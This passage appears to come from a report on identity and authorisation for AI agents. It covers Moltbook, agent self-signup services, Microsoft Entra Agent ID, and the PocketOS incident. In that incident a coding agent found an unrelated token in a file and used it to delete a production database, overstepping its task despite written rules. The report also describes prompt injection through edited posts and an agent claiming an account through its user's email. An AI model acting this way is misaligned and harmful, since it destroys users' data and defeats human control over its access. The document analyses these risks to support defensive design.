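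The agents that read the site were also at risk. Roytburg (2026) noted in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that many ran on OpenClaw, agent software with access to its users' files and passwords. An attacker who could edit posts could plant a prompt injection, text that tries to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. Wiz changed a live post to prove that such edits were possible. Neither Wiz nor Gizmodo reported that an attacker had taken over agents this way.

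The unclaimed accounts made the keys difficult to replace. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that new keys would lock out every agent, and that Moltbook couldn't send replacements without a contact for each owner. He assumed the old keys were still in use. But *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the site went offline for about 44 hours and reset every key, so people had to reconnect their agents by hand.

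Li used the restart to check a method for detecting human involvement. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Li measured the regularity with the coefficient of variation,

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the average time between an agent's posts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those times. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a value below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% had a value above 1, which he took as a sign of human prompting. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the authors had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Irregular posting can have other causes, such as an unreliable computer, and Li found no link between timing and the content of posts. But the restart result makes sense if the first agents to return were the ones whose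 users were paying attention.

### Moltbook under Meta

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta bought Moltbook in March for an undisclosed price and hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr. In an internal post quoted by TechRound, Meta executive Vishal Shah described the site as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners." Days after the purchase, Moltbook changed its terms to require users to take full responsibility for their agents' actions, according to Digital Today, which cites Business Insider.

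*Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian magazine Exame, found that on 1 October Moltbook listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000, or 7.3%, were verified and linked to a human. That share was up from about 1% at the start, but about 2.7 million agents still had no verified link to the user whom the terms hold responsible for them.

Claiming an agent now requires a confirmed email address as well as the post on X. The email address lets owners log in and manage their agent, according to a later copy of the instruction file on ClawHub, another directory. It also gives Moltbook a way to contact them. Moltbook also has a reverse captcha, a test meant to keep humans out, though Exame notes that a person can write a program that uses AI to solve it.

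Rate limits now exist too, but they don't seem to apply to everyone. The public limit is one post every 30 minutes, or 48 a day. Exame found an account that averaged 410 posts a day, and could not establish whether it was exempt. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts in Exame's sample for June to September.

### Services that plan for the claim

Moltbook gave an agent an account and hoped that a person would follow. Edge, a hosting service, sets limits for the period before that happens. Suppose the potter's agent wants to publish her shop there. According to Edge's *Agent Self-Signup*, it would proceed like this:

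1. The agent generates a pair of cryptographic keys and asks Edge for a challenge.
2. It signs the challenge with the private key, which proves that it holds the key but doesn't identify anyone.
3. It solves a small computing puzzle, known as a proof of work.
4. Edge returns an account and a credential, and the agent can publish a simple site at once.
5. The agent gives Edge the potter's email address, and Edge sends her a claim link.
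6. She signs in with that address, reviews what the agent has set up and takes ownership.

The puzzle makes mass registration take more computing. The agent has to find a string whose hash, a random-looking number, begins with $d$ zero bits. Each attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-d}$, so the agent needs $2^d$ attempts on average. Edge typically sets $d$ to 20, which takes about a million attempts and a second of computing. At that rate, one machine could open 1.5 million accounts in 17 days and a hundred machines could do it in about four hours, so the puzzle alone wouldn't stop a fleet the size of Moltbook's. But Edge raises the difficulty when it detects abuse, and each extra bit doubles the expected number of attempts. At $d = 30$, one account would take about 17 minutes. Edge also limits signups from each network address.

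Until someone claims the account, it has a budget of zero and no payment card. The agent can publish static pages, store files and manage domain records within the free limits. For anything billable, it can only do a dry run, which shows the expected cost. If nobody claims the account, Edge deletes it and everything in it after about seven days.

Cloudinary, which stores and processes images and videos, gives the agent much less freedom. According to its *Agent account creation API*, the agent sends its user's email address and receives credentials immediately, but they don't work until the user opens the verification email and sets a password. If the user doesn't do this within 24 hours, Cloudinary disables the account. The agent must also state which model it uses and why it wants the account. Nobody checks these answers, but an investigator could start from them.

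Inkbox gives agents their own email addresses. According to a copy of its instructions at SharedContext, an agent receives an address and a key at signup and is limited to ten messages a day while the account is unclaimed. To lift the limit, the human gives the agent a six-digit code, and the agent submits it.

Alongside the Stripe arrangement, Cloudflare offers accounts that agents open first and people claim later. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 19 June that an agent could publish a site to a temporary account, which Cloudflare deletes after 60 minutes unless someone claims it.

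| Service | What the agent can do before a claim | What happens without a claim | What the claimant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, October 2026 | Hold a name and a key | The agent still counts as registered | An email address and an X account |
| Edge | Publish a simple site within free limits | Edge deletes everything after about seven days | The email address the agent gave |
| Cloudinary | Nothing | Cloudinary disables the account after 24 hours | The email address the agent gave |
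| Inkbox | Send ten messages a day | The daily limit stays | A six-digit code |
| Cloudflare temporary account | Publish and test a site with a database | Cloudflare deletes everything after 60 minutes | The claim link and a Cloudflare login |

### What the agent gains by not waiting

Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, argue for letting an agent open an account before a person claims it. The signup screens that slow a developer down are "a hard stop" for an agent working in the background. Agents also work by trial and error, so they need an easy way to publish a draft, look at the result and try again. Chatterjee and colleagues also acknowledge a commercial reason, since a blocked agent may take its work to another host.

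How much this helps the potter depends on how long the account lasts. Suppose her agent finishes the shop at 11 p.m. and she wakes at 7 a.m. On Edge, the site stays online overnight and she can claim it when she wakes. On Cloudflare, the account lasts an hour, so the agent could test the site that night but would have to publish it again in the morning. On Cloudinary, the agent can't use its credentials until she activates them, and she has until 11 p.m. the next day to do that.

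### Who answers for an unclaimed account

While an account is unclaimed, the service pays for the agent's usage, so it has good reason to keep the free limits low. It has less reason to worry about problems the agent causes for outsiders. For example, an Inkbox agent can write to strangers before anyone has claimed it. OpenTrain AI's *Register Agent* advertises that an agent can start publishing jobs within minutes, with "no email, no human in the loop", so people may spend time applying for a job that no identifiable employer has offered.

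Limits on each account don't help much if one person can open many. Each unclaimed Inkbox account can send ten messages a day, so someone with a thousand of them could send ten thousand. A limit on creating accounts therefore matters as much as a limit on using them, and Moltbook initially didn't limit account creation.

The prospect of a claim doesn't deter misuse either. The potter will claim her shop to keep it, but someone who put up a fake bank page to collect passwords has no reason to come back. Deleting the account after an hour removes the page but doesn't undo the harm, and the host has no customer to ban or sue. An unclaimed tier like Edge's is therefore reasonable for a test page but poorly suited to sending email or hiring people. Pulumi, which makes tools for managing cloud services, similarly withholds operations that require a verified email address until a person has claimed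 the account, according to its *AI Agents* documentation.

### What a claim proves

Claiming an account by email proves control of a mailbox. If the potter's agent can read her email, it could open the link itself, and the record would wrongly show that a person had claimed the account. Pulumi rejects a claim that comes from the agent's own account, but this wouldn't stop an agent using its user's login. The claim link also needs protection because it grants ownership of the account, as InfoQ (2026) notes of Cloudflare's version.

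The wrong person could also claim the account. Cloudinary emails whatever address the agent supplies. If the agent mistypes the potter's address and a stranger sets a password, the stranger becomes the owner of an account whose key her agent holds. *User claimed*, part of the guidance for agent registration from the login company WorkOS, describes a safer procedure. The agent shows its user a six-digit code, which she types into the service after signing in. A stranger wouldn't have the code. The service's normal sign-in, including any second factor such as a code from her phone, is also harder for an agent to pass alone.

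The agent's original key may still work after a person claims the account. WorkOS warns that anyone who copied the key before the claim keeps their access and gains the wider permissions that come with it, unless the service forces a replacement. Pulumi deletes the agent's old token once the account is claimed. It also shows the claimant a list of what the agent created before they accept the account.

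## Who may create agent identities in a company: Microsoft Entra Agent ID

The potter has one agent and knows she started it. In a large company, employees build agents in several products, other software creates more, and the IT department has to control what all these agents can access. Many companies already keep their employees' accounts in Microsoft Entra ID, a directory that checks who is signing in and issues tokens for other services. Each company has its own separate part of the directory, which Microsoft calls a tenant. Entra Agent ID adds accounts for agents to this directory.

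### Blueprint, agent identity and user account

A blueprint is a template for one kind of agent. According to Microsoft, it records who built the agent and which permissions the agent needs, and it holds the credentials for signing in. When a company adds a blueprint to its tenant, Entra creates a local record called the blueprint principal, so a vendor can offer one blueprint to many companies.

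An agent identity is the account of a single agent made from the blueprint. It can have its own permissions, but it has no key of its own. The security firm Compass Security tested this for Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) and could add credentials only to the blueprint. An agent working by itself signs in like this:

1. The software that runs the agent presents the blueprint's credential and names one agent identity.
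2. Entra returns an exchange token for that identity.
3. The software trades the exchange token for an access token to the service the agent wants to use.

Anyone who holds the blueprint's credential can therefore sign in as any of its agents.

Some agents need a mailbox or have to use a service that accepts only user accounts. Microsoft lets such an agent have a second account, called the agent's user account. This account has no password or passkey and works only with a token issued to its agent identity, so nobody can sign in to it on an ordinary login page. Each agent identity can have at most one such account.

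### Who can create each of them

People and software can create all three objects through Entra's administration website, command-line tools or programming interface. Microsoft requires a different role or permission for each.

| Object | What a person needs | What software acting alone needs |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | The Agent ID Developer or Agent ID Administrator role | The permission `AgentIdentityBlueprint.Create` |
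| Agent identity | One of those two roles, the AI Administrator role, or ownership of the blueprint | The permission `AgentIdentity.Create.All`, or the credential of an admitted blueprint |
| Agent's user account | The Agent ID Administrator or User Administrator role | The permission `AgentIdUser.ReadWrite.All`, or the credential of an admitted blueprint plus a separate grant |

An administrator can loosen the restriction in the first row. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a website that publishes AI-written summaries of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes a setting that lets any user in the tenant create blueprints. That website is the only source here for the setting.

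Two other routes don't depend on these roles. Employees can build agents in Microsoft products such as Copilot Studio. When the company enables Copilot Studio, it adds a blueprint to the tenant, and it then creates an identity for each agent. Administrators control this through the product's settings. An employee can also sign in to an outside vendor's agent and accept a consent page, which lets the vendor's blueprint into the tenant. A company can switch off this kind of consent, but Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* says this also blocks consent to ordinary applications.

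Once a blueprint is in the tenant, software with the blueprint's credential can create agent identities, and change or delete the ones it has created. Entra grants this permission automatically, and administrators can't revoke it. Compass Security found the permission in the blueprint principal's tokens even when the administration website showed no such grant. An administrator can stop new identities only by disabling or removing the blueprint principal. The permission to create user accounts is easier to control because an administrator has to grant it and can revoke it.

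### One approval, 200 agents

Suppose a supermarket chain with 200 branches buys a stock-ordering agent from a vendor. An administrator reads the list of permissions on the consent page and accepts. The vendor's software then creates an agent identity for each branch, and all 200 receive the permissions that the blueprint passes on. The administrator has made one decision for all of them. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing each agent separately would have taken about 67 hours.

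Microsoft promotes one-time approval as the main benefit: "Approve a blueprint once, and every agent created from it inherits those settings." For 200 identical agents, this loses very little human oversight, and reading the same form 200 times would invite approval fatigue.

But the approval also covers agents the chain hasn't asked for. When an outside platform acts without a signed-in user, Microsoft limits it to 250 agent identities per blueprint, so the vendor's software could create 50 more. The limit doesn't apply to Microsoft's own platforms, including Copilot Studio.

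The agents' permissions can also grow after the approval. An agent inherits a permission if the blueprint marks it as inheritable and the company has granted it to the blueprint principal. The blueprint can list inheritable permissions one by one or allow all of them for a given service. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* says that with the second option, agents automatically receive any permission the company grants later. If one branch wants its agent to read calendars and the administrator grants this permission to the blueprint principal, the other 199 agents can read calendars too. Microsoft recommends starting with a short list of inheritable permissions.

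The chain could instead give unusual access to individual agents through Entra's access packages, which are bundles of permissions that can expire. An agent can request a package itself, its sponsor can request one for it, or an administrator can assign one directly. If three branches also want their agents to pay suppliers, the chain could use a package for those three. It would then make four decisions in total, three of them about the agents that could do the most damage.

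### What the approver can know

The administrator approves the blueprint before any of the 200 agents exist. She can see which permissions the vendor requests and check who the vendor is, but she can't see how many agents the software will create or what instructions each will receive.

This matters more when agents of one kind differ widely. In Copilot Studio, one employee might build an agent that answers questions about the canteen menu, while another builds one that answers questions about salaries. The company's decision to enable the product doesn't establish whether the salary agent is a good idea.

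Microsoft blocks some powerful permissions for agents, but the approver can't rely on these blocks to stop every dangerous request. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity and succeeded with 944. The firm classes six of these as dangerous, all of them for Microsoft's main programming interface. One lets an agent change other applications' credentials, although Microsoft blocks a very similar permission. The research took about two weeks, and Microsoft may have changed which permissions it blocks since then.

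The permissions are also hard to check afterwards. Compass Security found that inherited ones don't appear on the agent identity's own record. To find out what the agent at branch 137 can do, an administrator has to check the blueprint's settings and what the company has granted to the blueprint principal. Someone who checks only the agent's record could conclude that it has almost no access.

When a blueprint comes from an outside vendor, the vendor keeps the credential. Datadog Security Labs warns that whoever controls a blueprint controls all its agent identities, which may belong to many companies. Datadog sells security monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in such warnings, but Compass Security's tests support this one. The supermarket chain can't prevent a theft at the vendor by restricting its own administrators. The administrator is therefore also trusting the vendor to protect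 its keys, and she can't judge from a list of permissions how well it does so.

### A sponsor for every agent

Microsoft separates technical control of an agent from responsibility for it. An owner, who can be a person or another program, manages the agent's settings and credentials. A sponsor, who can be a person or a group, is responsible for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs the agent. Every new blueprint and agent identity must have a sponsor, while an owner is optional. A company can also give an agent's user account a manager, who can request access for it but can't change or delete it.

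Sponsors can disable an agent, delete it or change its sponsors, but they can't alter its settings. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, only an owner or an administrator can switch a disabled agent back on. This division is sensible because a sponsor such as a branch manager may notice that an agent is ordering too much milk but not know whether someone has fixed it.

Entra's sponsor field shows whom the company can ask about an agent, but it doesn't prove that this person agreed to be responsible or has heard of the agent. An employee who creates an agent through an application becomes its sponsor unless they name someone else or hold an agent administrator role. When software creates an agent without a signed-in user, the software must specify a sponsor. The vendor's program could name each branch manager, or the same person for all 200 agents. In Compass Security's test, a valid user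 name from the tenant was enough to fill the field.

If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra transfers the role to the sponsor's manager. Companies can also set up automatic emails to the manager and any co-sponsors. The transfer keeps a sponsor on record but doesn't give the manager the previous sponsor's knowledge of the agent. If a regional buyer who sponsored 40 agents resigns, her manager becomes responsible for 40 agents he may never have used. A company can make a group the sponsor instead, so that one departure matters less, but each member may then assume that someone else is paying attention.

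### Agents nobody remembers

Regular reviews could find agents that are no longer needed. On 12 May 2026, Microsoft (2026) told customers in an online discussion that companies still did these reviews manually and that it planned to automate more of them. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* has since listed previews of two such features. One prompts people periodically to reconfirm that an agent is still needed. The other notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455.

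An administrator has to turn on the inactivity policy. Because owners are optional, the administrator should also name someone else to receive the notices, or a warning about an ownerless agent may reach nobody. The policy can't catch a forgotten agent that is still working. If an agent emails a nightly sales report to a team that no longer reads it, Entra will count the agent as active, and the agent will keep its access to the sales data. Reconfirmation could catch this agent if the sponsor checks what it does before answering.

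### Disabling one agent or all of them

An administrator can disable a single agent identity, and its owner or sponsor can do so through a separate website. Disabling the blueprint stops all 200 agents and prevents the vendor's software from creating more. The best argument for blueprints is that nobody has to find the agents one by one in an emergency.

An administrator can stop every agent in the tenant with Conditional Access, a set of rules that Entra applies before it issues a token. A rule for agent identities isn't enough, so Microsoft describes separate rules for agents' user accounts and for agents that act on behalf of a signed-in person, using a token in that person's name. A blueprint can still create new identities under these rules, but the new agents can't sign in. Microsoft warns that a general block can break existing agents and push teams towards ordinary application accounts,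 which are harder to recognise as agents.

Deletion is slower and harder to undo. According to Microsoft, when an administrator deletes a blueprint, Entra deletes its agents in the background, which may take hours or days. The company has 30 days to restore them, but once the cleanup has run, someone has to restore each of the 200 separately. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the agents' user accounts. According to the page on deletion, the cleanup includes them, but according to the FAQ, they remain in the directory, unable to sign in, until someone deletes them by hand.

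### Telling people and agents apart in the logs

According to Microsoft, Entra's audit logs record a new agent identity as "Add service principal", the same entry used for an ordinary application, and a new agent's user account as "Add user". Someone who reads only these labels could mistake an agent for a new employee. The `agentType` field shows whether an account belongs to an agent, and `blueprintId` links the agent to its blueprint. The sign-in logs also have a filter for agents. Microsoft's FAQ still says that audit logs don't distinguish agents by default, and advises administrators to look up each account's identifier.

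For the supermarket chain, the logs would show the blueprint principal creating 200 agent identities. To find the human decision, an investigator would have to follow the link to the blueprint and look for the administrator's consent. If someone later deletes the blueprint, the log lists a background process called "Delete Agent Identities Task" as the actor for each agent's deletion, so the investigator has to go back to the blueprint to find out who was responsible. Entra's logs cover sign-ins and changes to the directory, so if an agent orders 9,000 litres of milk, the evidence will be in the ordering system.

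### Can a company list its agents?

Microsoft says it learned from the first preview of Entra Agent ID that few organisations knew how many agents they had. Microsoft is the vendor of a product meant to solve this problem, and it gives no figure, so its statement can't show how common the problem is.

An administrator can use Entra Agent ID to list every agent identity in the tenant, but some agents don't have one. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, registered some agents as ordinary applications. Microsoft began automatically moving the Copilot Studio ones to agent identities in September 2026, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. An agent that signs in with an employee's password is also missing from the list, because Entra records only the employee's identity. The number of agent identities is therefore a minimum count of the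 agents in use, and the missing agents aren't required to have a sponsor.

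## A token with too much power: the PocketOS database deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent used a credential that nobody had meant it to have. It was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS hosted its systems with Railway, a cloud company.

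The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. Some reports give the 25th, probably because PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted about it on X that day. In the post, he wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon" (quoted in Cape Argus, 2026).

### Nine seconds on a Friday

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It needed access to Railway to do that, so it looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's programming interface, or API,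 and nine seconds later the production database, which held the customers' live data, had been deleted.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of its actions whether or not that explanation is true.

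The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally cover it. Crane says that PocketOS also had its own safety rules in place, and concludes that written instructions to a model are only advisory. He cites an earlier case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

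On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours, but the recent data was missing for longer. Crane announced on Monday 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The recovery was apparently complete.

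### What Crane knew about the token

Crane says nothing warned him that a token made for domains could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. He describes every Railway token as "effectively root", meaning it gives full control, and says users can't limit one by operation, environment or resource.

Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. PocketOS followed "the path of least resistance" and got a token with more access than it needed.

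Railway's earlier documentation supports part of each account. An August 2025 copy of its *Public API Reference* already distinguished tokens limited to one team from personal tokens with access to all of a user's resources. So Crane was wrong that tokens couldn't be limited by resource, and Railway had published a warning of sorts in its documentation. But his complaint is about the process of creating the token. He was also right that tokens couldn't be limited by operation, because the documentation describes no token that can manage domains but not delete volumes.

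Railway's support forum shows how users ended up with the broadest token. In jjao's thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, from before the incident, a customer with a failing workspace token was told to use an account token, which gives access to everything the user can access. After the incident, another customer, Dave Weber, wanted to manage scheduled jobs and monitor deployments on one project. His tokens failed a test query that works only with account tokens, and he was advised to create a new token and choose "No workspace" from the menu.

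That label is easy to misread, because "No workspace" sounds like the least access, but the option grants the most. The test query, which is the first example in Railway's *Public API* guide, fails for narrower tokens. The guide includes a note about this, but someone who misses it could easily conclude that a narrow token is broken and replace it with an account token.

Railway knew that creating tokens by hand was error-prone. When it introduced an OAuth login in January, Railway (2026) described users copying a token into another product and hoping "they didn't mess up the permissions."

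### One decision at issuance, none at use

Crane made the human decision about access when he created the token. He meant to allow only changes to domains, but the token allowed everything his account could do. He or a colleague then left it where the agent could read it. When the agent used the token, no person decided whether the deletion should go ahead. Railway's API correctly determined that the token was valid and permitted the deletion. It couldn't enforce the limit Crane intended because the token didn't include it.

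In Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, asks why anyone gave an AI agent production credentials without a circuit breaker. By Crane's account, nobody did this deliberately. But PocketOS let the agent read files on a computer that held such a credential, which had the same effect. Some coding tools now have an automated reviewer that can block an agent's search for stray credentials.

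Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system should authorise each tool call when it happens. The system should check that the action falls within what a person delegated for the task, which a valid credential alone doesn't establish. They draw on complete mediation, an old security principle that requires a check on every access. For PocketOS, though, such checks would have helped only if Railway had known what the token was for, so the person who issues a credential has to record its purpose in a form that software can enforce.

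The token also made actions hard to attribute, as a shared password does. Abdelwahab says the API treated the request like any command from a developer or an automated deployment.

### The same request with less access

Railway offers four levels of access. A team shares a workspace, each project within it is one application, and each environment is one version of that application, such as staging or production.

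| Access | What it reaches | What the agent's request would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in all workspaces | Delete the production volume, as it did |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Delete the volume if production is in that workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Fail with a staging token, but possibly succeed with a production one |
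| OAuth | Workspaces or projects the user selects, at a chosen level | Fail with viewer access, but possibly succeed with more access until the token expires |

A workspace token would probably not have saved the database. Crane needed to manage the domains of live services, so he would have chosen the workspace that contained production.

A project token might not have prevented the deletion. A token for staging shouldn't work on production, but customers' domains normally lead to the production environment. The narrowest token Crane could have chosen for his domain work would therefore probably have been a production token, and the agent could have found that one instead.

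It is unclear whether Railway would have let a project token delete the volume. Some years earlier, a customer called pascal found that project tokens couldn't run certain queries, even about services within their scope. Such restrictions might have protected PocketOS by accident, but they also give users a reason to stop using narrow tokens.

With OAuth, the user chooses the resources and a level of access. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists viewer, member and admin levels for workspaces. Viewer access would probably have prevented the deletion, but Crane couldn't have used it to change domains either. A grant for a project isn't limited to one environment, so in that respect it is broader than a project token.

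The expiry time would have made more difference. Railway's OAuth access tokens last an hour, so one left over from earlier domain work would probably have expired before the agent found it. A token that could only change domains would still have suited the job best.

### Railway's changes

Before the incident, users who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that API deletions would have the same 48-hour period. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* explains that the agent had called an older operation without the delay.

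Railway also began to delay the deletion of backups. Crane had blamed the loss on Railway's practice of storing a volume's backups with the volume. Railway had warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups." According to Abdelwahab, the agent's request made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disasters. He doesn't say which copy the company used to recover the data. Crane had spent a weekend believing that three months of data might be lost.

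Under the new rules, he could probably have undone the deletion the same afternoon, because he noticed it and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. PocketOS would still have gone offline until he restored the volume.

The delay doesn't cover every way to lose data. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) describes a customer who accidentally replaced a database volume on 7 May. According to the forum reply, a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours through an emailed link, but there was "no path forward" for a wiped one. In August, Railway still warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. An agent that wipes a volume can therefore do more lasting damage than one that deletes it.

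Two days is also a short time over a weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on Friday, the deletion becomes permanent at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before most office staff return.

Railway's own agent, which customers can use from the dashboard, prepares destructive changes for a person to review before they take effect. In May, a customer reported that this agent had erased his data (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's support bot read his screenshots and replied that the changes were marked "Discarded", so the data should still be there. He did not confirm this in the thread. If the bot was right, the review step worked, although the agent's description of what it had done frightened the customer.

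### Browser consent and its limits

Abdelwahab recommends that outside agents connect through Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving AI applications access to tools. De Arkland writes in *Better Rails for Agents* that the user approves the connection in a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can access, and that no token file stays on the computer.

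Railway offered this safer route before the deletion. By Crane's account, it was promoting the server the day before, and documentation from early April shows that it already limited OAuth access tokens to one hour. PocketOS's agent used an older token instead.

Abdelwahab's claim that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server offers only predefined tools goes too far. An agent connected to this server can still send requests directly to the API if it finds another token on the computer. One of the predefined tools also passes requests in ordinary language to Railway's own agent, so even a short list of tools can allow a wide range of actions.

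Railway has since changed its default connection. According to its current MCP documentation, the default now reuses the login from Railway's command-line tool, so users don't have to authenticate again. Users who want to choose particular workspaces and projects have to connect with OAuth instead. The server marks destructive tools but relies on the agent's software to ask for confirmation.

### Safer ways to issue a credential

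The simplest rule is least privilege, which means giving each task only the access it needs. This takes time at the start and again whenever the agent needs access it wasn't given. If a narrow token takes two extra minutes to set up and the agent stops twice for more access, for five minutes each time, the task takes 12 minutes longer.

Least privilege can also conflict with auditability. Railway's MCP server needs a user's identity for billing and audit trails, so it doesn't accept project tokens, the only Railway tokens limited to a single environment.

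A forgotten credential is dangerous for less time if it expires quickly, but renewals can delay the agent if a person has to approve them. With one-hour tokens, a run like the 25-hour Codex run mentioned earlier would need 24 renewals. If the agent waited five minutes for each approval, the run would take two hours longer.

Programs can avoid this wait with a refresh token, a second credential they use to get new access tokens automatically. But someone who steals a usable refresh token can also keep getting access. A user can cancel the refresh token, but on Railway, access tokens already issued can keep working for up to an hour. Expiry also does not stop an agent from misusing a fresh token, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

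A consent form is more useful when it names the resource as well as the type of access. "Change the project called customer bookings" is much more informative than "project member". Choosing a project from a list might take half a minute. Railway may skip the form if the user has already approved the same or broader access, unless the program requests that it be shown every time. Skipping the form saves time, but the user loses the chance to notice that the agent no longer needs a project.

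### Who delivers the credential

Emerson (2026), in *User-Mediated Credential Delivery as a Complementary Authorization Primitive for AI Agents*, proposes that users define an agent's access before it asks for any. The process works like this:

1. The user logs in to the service and opens a page for managing connections.
2. She chooses what the agent can do and for how long.
3. The service shows her a connection credential once.
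4. She copies the credential and gives it to the agent.
5. The agent exchanges it for an access token with the permissions she chose.
6. The service checks and logs each request, and she can cancel the access at any time.

In this design, the agent receives a secret but can't grant itself access. Emerson argues that when an agent starts an approval request, the user has to judge a question she didn't frame, perhaps under time pressure. A prompt injection could make the agent ask for something harmful in misleading words. With his method, the injected text has no automatic way to obtain new permissions.

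This protection works only if the agent cannot use the user's logged-in browser, where it could open the connection page itself. Emerson's company, AgentAdmit, has built a version and has a patent pending, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal. The draft reports no trial with users.

Railway introduced OAuth login partly so that users wouldn't have to copy tokens, while Emerson sees the copying as a safeguard. Copying can leave a secret in a file, which was the problem PocketOS had. Emerson reduces this risk by making the connection credential work only once and suggesting that it expire after about 15 minutes. The more important protection seems to be the page where the user chooses the permissions, which a service could also provide if it delivered the credential automatically.

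If setting up each connection takes three minutes, a task that uses four services needs 12 minutes of a person's time before it starts. Responding to a request for more access takes longer than clicking "approve", because the user has to go to the service and create a new grant. A refusal that named the missing permission could have led the PocketOS agent to ask Crane a useful question, but the refusal would have helped only if there had been no other token for the agent to find.

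### Reads, changes and irreversible operations

A service can also sort requests by risk, much like the deny and allow rules described earlier. It can allow reads and reversible changes within the agent's scope, and require a person to approve anything irreversible. Suppose a task involves 170 reads, 28 reversible changes and 2 irreversible operations, and each approval takes five minutes. Requiring approval for everything would add nearly 17 hours. Requiring it for the changes and the irreversible operations would add two and a half hours, and requiring it only for the irreversible operations would add ten minutes.

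These savings depend on sorting the operations correctly. Reading a log may be harmless, but reading a service's settings can reveal passwords that let the agent do much more. Deleting a test volume and deleting a production volume are the same operation in the API, so the rules must also depend on what the volume contains.

### Why APIs don't ask "Are you sure?"

Crane's first demand is that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. He complains that Railway's API didn't require anyone to type "DELETE". One objection is that APIs are used by programs, which have no prompt to type it into. Abdelwahab points out that developers expect a valid request to run, and many rely on this for automated jobs. Under Crane's rule, a cleanup script that runs at 3 a.m. couldn't delete anything until a person confirmed it.

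A confirmation field in the request wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent can fill it in. Railway's local MCP server previews a destructive action and then requires `confirm: true`. This might make an agent reconsider, but it doesn't prove that a person agreed. Crane therefore suggests asking for confirmation through a separate channel, such as email or text message. A person could also sign an approval for that single action, as some payment systems require.

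Reversible deletion avoids the wait. The API accepts the request immediately, the script continues, and a person has 48 hours to object. This puts the person on the loop instead of in it. If $w$ is again the average wait, $p$ the share of deletions that are mistakes, and $r$ the time needed to notice and repair one, then allowing deletions and undoing the mistakes takes less time when

$$p \cdot r < w$$

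If each approval takes five minutes and repairing a mistake takes an hour, undoing mistaken deletions is faster than approving every deletion as long as fewer than about 8% are wrong. PocketOS needed about three days to get its data back. At that repair time, approval is faster once more than about one deletion in 860 is a mistake. This comparison favours approval by assuming that the person catches every error. It also leaves out the harm to the rental firms' customers while the database is missing, which makes undoing look better than it is.

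Undo can replace approval only if the agent can't disable undo. Abdelwahab observes that after making a mistake, an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. Railway's list of tools for agents includes one that deletes backups, so an agent trying to clean up after a bad deletion might remove the copy its user needs. A token that can delete a volume therefore shouldn't also be able to delete that volume's backups or shorten the 48-hour undo period.

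Undo can't reverse a data leak, just as it can't recall a sent email. To prevent an agent from leaking PocketOS's customer records, either the token would have to lack permission to publish them or a person would have to approve publication first.

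## From permission prompts to an automated reviewer: Claude Code

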